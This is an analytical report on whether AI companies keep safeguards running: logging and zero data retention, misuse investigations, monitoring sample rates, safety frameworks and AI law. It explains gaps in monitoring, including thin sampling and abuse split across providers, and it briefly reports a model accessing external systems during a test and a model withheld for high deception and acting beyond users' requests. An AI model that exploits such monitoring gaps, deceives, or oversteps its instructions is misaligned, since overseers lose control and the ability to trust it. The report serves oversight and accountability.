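Anthropic has not published a list of the customers who refused. It says that adding a company that stores sensitive data can force a business to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices. Anthropic discussed the problem with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and with a quarter of the 100 largest US companies. Those companies helped design the replacement, but they may not all have refused Fable.

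In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Within a week, OpenAI instead promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero data retention for its most advanced models. OpenAI conceded that its existing checks for customers who use it judged each interaction separately, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to look for patterns across interactions.

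On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that lets businesses keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it was responding to customers' feedback "on price, data retention, and safeguards". Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, calls the change a reversal, which is accurate for eligible customers, but the retention requirement still applies to everyone else. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* tells customers with zero data retention to turn on logging before they use a Covered Model, unless Anthropic has expressly exempted them. The requirement also covers the newer Fable 5.2.

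How much the rule cost Anthropic is unknown. Mowshowitz blames it for part of the third-quarter slowdown and points to page 49 of the S-1, where the company discusses the problem. The timing is consistent with his claim, since the rule applied without the September exemption for about two-thirds of that quarter.

Price is a strong rival explanation for Fable's slow start. Willison (2026) cites billing data from 70,000 companies that use Ramp's payment cards. In July, Fable 5 had 8% of spending in Ramp's breakdown of Anthropic's models, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 had 28%. Many of these companies probably never had zero data retention, so they had no exemption to lose. The data are little evidence about large banks and hospitals, where retention was more likely to be the deciding factor.

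### What the exemption gives up

Until the new system is ready, exempt customers can use Fable with no 30-day log, although Anthropic had called the log "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. Thieves can steal a bank's API key and use it for a cyberattack, even though Anthropic may reasonably think that the bank itself is unlikely to be planning one. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks made through compromised accounts only by looking at many requests over time.

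The new system will scan a rolling window of traffic and send its flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then provide the staff to review them. Anthropic does not charge for the system, and customers who store their own data pay their cloud provider to do so. Anthropic therefore keeps the sale and has less to store and review, which helps its margin.

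This arrangement suits theft, because a business wants to know if someone else is using its account. It works less well if the culprit runs the business, since the warning goes to the culprit. It could also miss an operation that uses keys stolen from several companies, unless someone combined what each victim saw. OpenAI's design might handle this better, because its software will send OpenAI a label for the type of activity it detects, without the conversation. But an investigator who sees only "network intrusion" cannot tell a criminal from a security firm hired to test a client's defences.

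### The case for keeping less

Anyone who holds a log may have to hand it over. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data. Not storing data protects customers more completely than any contract or promise about who may read a log.

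Thieves and careless insiders are another danger. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key for models that included Mythos Preview, then one of its most restricted models. The key gave them access to that model for about two weeks, but not to customer data. The incident shows that even a company with strong reasons to protect its systems can leave them vulnerable.

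AI agents make a leak of logs more serious. A chatbot's log may contain a few pasted paragraphs, but an agent that works for days can read a company's documents, code and internal messages, and much of that may end up in the log. The provider also decides which conversations to flag as suspicious. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has disclosed its exact criteria for flagging.

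The new systems address only some of these objections. Software that scans a conversation has to read it, even if no employee does. When the two companies announced their systems, neither had published an independent audit or explained whether a court could demand logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

Keeping logs only for the riskiest models is a sensible compromise. A hospital can still summarise records with an older model under zero data retention, while Anthropic keeps logs for the model that could do the most damage in a cyberattack. But that is also the model many customers most want to use, so commercial pressure against logging affects the most important logs.

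### What investigators find

Anthropic has a dedicated Threat Intelligence team that investigates sophisticated misuse. Its September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The cases have links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

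In one case, a group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It set up AI agents that checked whether security software could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. An honest programmer might ask for many of the individual steps, such as registering a web address or debugging a program, so the wider pattern was important evidence.

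Anthropic found only one case of misuse on Fable or Mythos, which involved using the model's answers to train a competitor. This may mean the classifiers and logs deterred or stopped attackers. But Fable had been available for less than three months of the period, it cost more than other models, and investigators may have missed cases.

OpenAI's reports tend to cover fewer cases in detail. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, describes just two groups of accounts. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. Its members also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, from which OpenAI's investigators learned how they planned to avoid detection on Facebook. Stored conversations can reveal an operation's plans as well as its output.

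OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a count of disrupted networks that works out to about two a month. Automated enforcement operates on a much larger scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, so people can have investigated only a tiny fraction of them. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about one in ten of those appealed.

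### What the companies leave out

Neither company's reports give the size of its investigations team, the share of traffic it examines or an estimate of what it misses. The number of published cases is a poor substitute for these figures. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found. A company could halve its team and still publish as many case studies as before if it had been solving more cases than it published.

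Some investigations begin with an outside tip. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI says it began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic also learned of the contractors with the API key from an outside tip. Sharing leads is good practice, since a scammer's messages may look worse on WhatsApp than the requests that produced them. But in both cases, the company's own monitoring had not yet caught the problem.

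Investigators can also miss harm because nobody has asked them to look for it. OpenAI's team was not yet searching for signs of psychological distress in March 2025, when the company's leaders first noticed the problem because users emailed them about strange conversations with ChatGPT. Storing more data would not have helped the team find it sooner. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during such conversations, including nine who went to hospital and three who died, according to its article in Khaleej Times. OpenAI has since started searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

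### Why a small random sample misses linked abuse

A company that wants to save money on monitoring might examine a random sample of conversations. Suppose ten conversations belong to one fraud, and the company reviews 1% of all conversations. It has a 99% chance of missing any particular one, so its chance of seeing at least one of the ten is

**1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%**

Seeing one conversation may not be enough, because each might look harmless alone. The chance of seeing two or more, which could then be compared, is only about 0.4%. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one, the company would need to review about 21% of all conversations.

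Logs make even a small sample more useful, because a reviewer who notices one odd conversation can look up the account's other conversations, and then other accounts with the same payment card or the same wording.

The company could instead choose 1% of accounts and review everything in them. If one account held all ten conversations, the company would have only a 1% chance of choosing it, but would then see the whole fraud. If the fraudster used ten accounts, the chance of choosing at least one would again be about 10%.

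Anthropic samples some of its own internal traffic even more thinly. According to ai.rud.is, an AI monitor checks 25% of the important actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At 0.2%, the chance of catching at least one of ten linked requests is about 2%. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August all happened on traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate, according to the same blog. These figures do not describe how Anthropic monitors customers, but they show that a company with a monitoring system can still leave some traffic mostly unchecked.

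Running a cheap classifier over everything and having staff investigate the most suspicious accounts is a better use of their time than having them review a random sample. But a classifier finds what its designers expected, so a random sample is still useful for discovering new kinds of misuse.

### Models sold or run by other companies

A developer may see much less when customers reach its model through another company. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company handles the data and keeps any retained conversations in its own systems. Anthropic's investigators would probably have to rely on Amazon or Google to notice a pattern or share the records. An attacker who split an operation between Anthropic's own API and Bedrock would leave some of the evidence with Anthropic and some with Amazon. Similarly, Microsoft does not give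 OpenAI access to the prompts it stores for Azure OpenAI customers.

Many people use these models through another company's app, and the model's developer may see an app with a million users as a single customer. OpenAI expects app owners with zero data retention to make their users follow the rules, but a small business may have nobody to do that.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how it is used once someone else runs it. The host could keep logs but has little commercial reason to, because logging would add some cost and legal exposure, and customers who want privacy might choose a rival. Zero data retention therefore saves a low-price host money and helps it attract customers. If users run the model on their own hardware, no outside company has any records to investigate.

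People who run serious abuse operations already move between models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats the warning that an operation may use different models at different stages, so a provider with complete logs could still see only one stage.

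Stricter monitoring may push some misuse towards unmonitored models, but it does not drive everyone away. OpenAI has reported that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. Yet the two Chinese networks in its June 2026 report used ChatGPT, disguising their location because OpenAI blocks access from China. OpenAI could not determine why they had chosen it.

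## Have AI companies' voluntary promises held under commercial pressure?

The record is mixed, and most of it concerns research or testing before release. OpenAI reportedly gave a safety research team a small fraction of the computing power it had promised, but in September 2026 it shelved a model that fell short of its safety standard. Few promises cover runtime safeguards. The clearest is Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the first version. Anthropic seems to have largely kept it.

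### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, a policy for handling the most severe risks of their models. Some promises in these frameworks require the company to test a model and show that its safeguards work before release, while others require it to keep a safeguard running afterwards. A company can keep every promise about testing and still spend less on monitoring a year later.

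In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and threat intelligence. Anthropic may change the details but says the measures will remain at least as robust.

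This promise covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic leaves less catastrophic harms to its usage policy and other work. It also promises to keep logs of its own AI development, but not of customers' conversations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is mostly about release. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. One way to meet this test is to show that monitoring can stop malicious users before they do an "unacceptable" amount of harm. After release, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. It does not promise to screen a certain share of traffic or to respond within a certain time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level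 of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That excludes romance scams, suicides and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, choosing to address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Its work against influence operations therefore depends partly on investigators, and the framework does not require a minimum number of them.

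OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. OpenAI names classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as tools it uses after launch, and says monitoring may work better than pre-release testing against harmful manipulation. But the framework sets no minimum level for any of these tools. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, again lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among its defences.

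Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company will release a model with dangerous capabilities only if its safeguards, which can include monitoring, reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), had earlier said it would keep reviewing and updating safeguards after release, but a review could conclude that a model needs less monitoring. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

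| Company | Before release | While the model is in use | If rivals do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a risk analysis for any much more capable model | Keep chemical and biological classifiers at least as robust as the first version | Keep its own plans, but not its recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Review safeguards that seem to be failing | May lower its requirements on three conditions |
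| Google | Reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level | Keep reviewing and updating safeguards | May count rivals' weak safeguards when judging its own risk |

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition would be very easy to meet if the rival had no safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

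Google allows itself similar flexibility with fewer conditions. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. That may well be true, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere loses little when Google blocks a request. But by this reasoning, a small host that never paid for monitoring can weaken the case for monitoring at a much larger company, just when customers could most easily leave for a cheaper, less restrictive service.

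Anthropic's policy has become more dependent on what its rivals do. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only with the required safeguards, or with interim measures if it could not put those safeguards in place immediately. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

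Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also said that it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it (Anthropic, 2026).

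The risk of falling behind rivals is a serious argument about pausing development, but it gives little reason to drop a classifier that adds 1% to compute spending. Anthropic would not lose its place among the leading developers over that expense. The argument applies better to logging, because customers who dislike it can switch to a rival. Anthropic exempted eligible customers from its 30-day rule, but this broke no promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had never covered customers' logs.

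The rewrite also shows that the old wording did little to bind the company. If Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other developers, it could have said so in 2023. Instead, it changed the terms when it thought they might become too costly to follow.

Competition can raise standards under the new policy too. If a rival adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it may not delay a release to do so.

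### OpenAI's broken and doubtful promises

In mid-2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was meant to prevent future AI from disempowering or killing humanity. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation found that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, and that OpenAI later dissolved the team.

Tech Brew reports no reply from OpenAI about the computing power. Sam Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The team did research rather than customer monitoring, so its treatment is relevant to runtime safeguards only by analogy. But chips were scarce, and OpenAI could use the same chips for products. A company faces a similar choice between screening requests and serving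 more customers.

In August 2026, OpenAI reportedly closed another safety team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the closure as part of a restructuring. It is unclear who took over the work, though the company was still assessing its models that month. Under the Preparedness Framework, an advisory group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, so OpenAI could close the team without technically breaking its promise. But the group relies on reports, and it cannot judge a risk well if nobody has time to investigate the risk and write it up.

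The New York Times reported in September 2026 that warnings from OpenAI staff about monitoring during internal tests had gone unheeded. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It published this account after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

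These gaps affected tests inside the company. The company could make a similar decision about customers by screening only the requests it considers riskiest, which would save money but work only if it has guessed correctly which requests are dangerous.

### Promises kept at a cost

OpenAI's response to the incident was expensive. It paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring. Probes now check every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

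OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, and says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to research. If inference cost 50 cents per dollar of revenue, the same overhead on customers' traffic would cost another 10 cents. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept a much higher overhead for monitoring than the 1% of Anthropic's screening system, at least in research after a serious incident. It has not promised to monitor customers this closely.

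It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its written promise. The Preparedness Framework says that if a model reaches "Critical" cyber capability, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On August 7, the company determined that its Astra models might have reached that level. It kept many Astra projects paused but allowed some training and testing under stricter security. OpenAI could argue that the evidence was preliminary, or that its new security rules met the standard the framework required. A critic could answer that OpenAI had promised to halt development and let some of it continue. By October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* included a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

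The strongest evidence that OpenAI will give up sales for safety came on September 28. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue at the time, so it had a strong commercial reason to launch.

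That decision concerned a test before release, and promises about such tests are more visible than promises about monitoring. Journalists and customers notice when a model does not appear, and the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. Nobody outside the company would have noticed if it had assigned fewer people to review flagged conversations that week. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to hold the model back, because a deceptive model might have upset paying customers.

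On the same day, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training it had paused. It was still working on a framework for this.

Anthropic has also accepted costs. It tightened enforcement in August and September 2026 despite warning investors about slower growth, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

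### Has Anthropic kept its classifier promise?

Anthropic's newer classifiers did at least as well as the first version in the company's tests, as its policy requires. But Anthropic has published no such evidence for the biology classifier it loosened in August 2026.

The clearest lapse in practice was the eleven-month fault that left outside contractors' traffic without the biology classifiers. It may not have formally breached the policy in force for most of that time, which allowed different safeguards for sufficiently trusted users. But the policy relied on access controls and monitoring for those users, and the fault also stopped the system from recording flags.

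Outsiders know about the lapse because Anthropic described it in a risk report. The company now has to publish these reports every three to six months. It must either keep to the safeguards it describes in them or report noteworthy changes. So if Anthropic counted logging as a safeguard in the August report, it should explain in the next one how the exemption from 30-day logging changed the risk.

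Anthropic has also admitted smaller failures. Its log of policy changes lists several from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that a tight deadline led to rushed work. The explanation is reasonable and the delay was trivial. But if a company often relaxes a rule after missing it, its compliance record will make its safety work look better than it is.

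### Can company governance resist margin pressure?

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps a board that already wants to keep an expensive safeguard, but it does not require the board to employ a particular number of reviewers. Directors could argue that lower prices or faster growth also benefit the public.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more specific powers, including electing a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to gain from a higher margin. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. If the company relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report, so the trust can veto the argument that competition is most likely to encourage.

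Most decisions about runtime safeguards would never reach the trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve risk reports themselves. The officer must also make sure the policy has enough resources, but the policy doesn't specify a budget. A manager who raises a classifier's threshold or leaves a reviewer's job unfilled might not need anyone else's approval. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy, but the trust has no general veto over changes.

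Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold, through their company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the seats the trust fills. Investors therefore cannot vote out the leadership for spending too much on safety. This protects safeguards only while the founders want to keep them, and the founders own a great deal of stock themselves, although each has pledged to give away 80% of it. They also lose this control if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

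An investor can weaken a company's promise through a contract, without voting, as happened at OpenAI. The company's charter said it would stop competing with a rival that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most work) and would help it instead. According to Tech Brew, notes by Dario Amodei, then a safety leader at OpenAI, describe this as his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received a veto over OpenAI merging with such a rival. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which gives him an interest in criticising OpenAI, but his claim is about the terms of a contract, which are easier to verify than a motive.

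OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Tech Brew reports that Altman's allies now fill the board that once had the power to dismiss him. The board may still insist on safety, as the Astra decision suggests, but outsiders have less reason to expect it to overrule Altman.

### What would make a promise checkable?

A promise should set a measurable level, because a promise to run "appropriate" monitoring is almost impossible to break. For example, a company could promise to review 95% of urgent flags within a day. The level should be a rate, since a company that promised 100 reviewers could keep its word even if its traffic tripled. Anthropic's classifier promise comes closest to setting a measurable level, because it uses an earlier system as the minimum. An auditor could check it by running the same secret set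 of attacks against the first version and the current one.

Outsiders need to know a company's results as well as its targets. Anthropic's regular risk reports could include the share of traffic screened, the share of urgent flags reviewed on time and the rate of missed attacks. The company could withhold the exact thresholds, since publishing them might help attackers.

An outside audit would show whether those figures were true. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes". A company could therefore pass by filing every report on time, even if its classifiers got worse. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out important information. OpenAI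 says it will use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available. To check runtime safeguards, an auditor would need to send test attacks to the live service and read a random sample of dismissed flags.

Advance notice of policy changes gives customers, employees and regulators time to object. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, which could mean no warning. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to publish a material change to its governance framework after making it. A company could promise 60 days' notice before weakening a safeguard, except in emergencies, which it would have to explain afterwards.

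A penalty for breaking a promise matters most when nobody is watching. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework sets a financial penalty for breaking it, although some laws now make parts of such documents enforceable. A company could tie executives' bonuses to its safeguard targets, or give business customers a refund if it missed them. To deter a breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed the saving. If cutting a safeguard saved $10 million and there was a one in ten chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. An audit that raised the chance to one in two would lower the threshold to $20 million.

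## Which laws require safeguards to be kept running?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to screen a set share of its traffic or employ enough people to read its flagged conversations. Most require a company to publish information or follow a safety plan that it wrote itself. Platform law requires more in some respects, but it did not prevent large cuts.

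### What platform law has achieved

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twice a year, these companies must publish how many people moderate content for EU users in each official EU language, and what qualifications and training those people have. They must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each language. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, also requires a company's management to ensure "adequate resources" for managing serious risks, but does not define "adequate". Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

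Outsiders have used the staffing figures to find gaps in language coverage. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, compared four companies' reports and found that the tables immediately showed how few moderators cover smaller languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the staffing figures with estimates of how much people post in each language and found that smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderators for their national language.

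The reports also show cuts that the law did not prevent. The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok added 64 moderators in the latest six months but also gained 9 million users, so the number of users per moderator rose by about 3%, from 49,000 to 50,600.

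The amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025, according to a study by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar cited in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. The study attributes the fall to changes in Meta's rules and its approach to content. The Act lets platforms decide which legal content to allow, so a company can reduce its moderation work by banning fewer kinds of posts.

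Britain's Online Safety Act works through codes of practice written by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom's *Service design and user choice* lists "effectively training and resourcing content moderation teams" among the steps a company can take. The codes ask large or risky services to set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and provide enough resources to meet them. This is closer to a duty to maintain capacity than the EU's staffing reports are, although each company sets its own targets. Ofcom has also decided to add a measure for crises, because companies' usual moderation may not be enough when illegal content spreads quickly (Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol*). The maximum fine under the Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

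The duties on illegal content took effect on March 17, 2025, and those on protecting children on July 25. Four weeks later, TikTok announced the plan that put several hundred of its British trust and safety jobs at risk. The plan did not necessarily break the law, because the codes require a well-resourced team but do not require it to be based in Britain.

Regulators have so far punished other failings. The European Commission fined X over transparency. Ofcom's first fines, in late 2025, included £20,000 for the message board 4chan, which had ignored requests for information, and £1 million for a pornography company with weak age checks. Enforcement also meets political opposition. The US government denounced the fine on X and calls the EU's Digital Services Act a tool of censorship, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*.

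There is no clear case of either law stopping a cut, but such a case would be hard to find because companies seldom announce layoffs they decided against. The best evidence of an effect comes from safety workers who told Platformer that new laws had forced attention to child safety. The laws seem to have changed what the remaining staff worked on more than how many remained.

Neither law was written for chatbots. The Digital Services Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a platform, and the Commission has opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X. Ofcom has said that the British law covers chatbots that search the web or let people share content with other users. Many private conversations with a chatbot therefore fell outside the law, and the British government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

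### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

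The accompanying Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. It has three parts that bear on runtime safeguards:

- **Monitoring after release.** A company must gather evidence on whether its model's risks remain acceptable. The code suggests several methods, including incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-preserving logging, but the company chooses among them. It must update its safety report on its most capable models at least every six months.
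- **Resources.** Management must see that the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code gives no minimum for any of these.
- **Incident reports.** A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it was involved in a death.

The code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that only official "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption that a company has complied. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models. The code also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation, so a company could follow it closely and still do little about romance scams.

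The Act's clearest minimum is for logs. High-risk systems must automatically record events, and both the provider and the business using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But EU lawmakers have postponed this rule. The European Parliament announced its approval on June 16 (*AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved the change later that month. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. One reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their April and August 2025 deadlines. They published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

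Even when the logging rule applies, an AI developer's investigators may have nothing to read. Mills points out that a business that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A bank that used Claude to assess loans could therefore keep the required logs itself while holding a zero data retention contract with Anthropic. The Act also requires records of events, such as when someone used the system, rather than the full text of every conversation.

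### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

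SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to screen all traffic for help with biological weapons, quietly screening only half would break the law. But the company could avoid a violation by first changing the framework and publishing the change within 30 days, or by keeping the framework vague from the start.

SB 243, another California law, covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to people unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. The protocol does not have to include a human reviewer. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals the chatbot made. A high number could mean more users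 in distress or a more sensitive classifier. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban and relies mainly on published plans and reports.

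| Law | Main duty for models in use | Status in December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep event logs for at least six months | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
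| California SB 53 | Follow a published framework and report critical incidents | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 243 | Maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol | In force, with yearly reports from July 2027 | At least $1,000 per violation, paid to the injured user |
| New York RAISE Act | Follow a published framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

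The penalties differ far more than the duties. Suppose a company would save $10 million by breaking its own framework. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The AI Office's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be about $1 billion on the $33.2 billion Anthropic earned in nine months. A chance of just over 1% of paying that fine would outweigh the saving. The AI Office is unlikely to impose the maximum for a modest lapse, but its fines can still grow with the company's revenue.

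Federal law could override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order left SB 53 in force, because blocking a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The possibility of either gives companies a reason not to build expensive systems solely to satisfy one state.

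### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguarding practices, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer.

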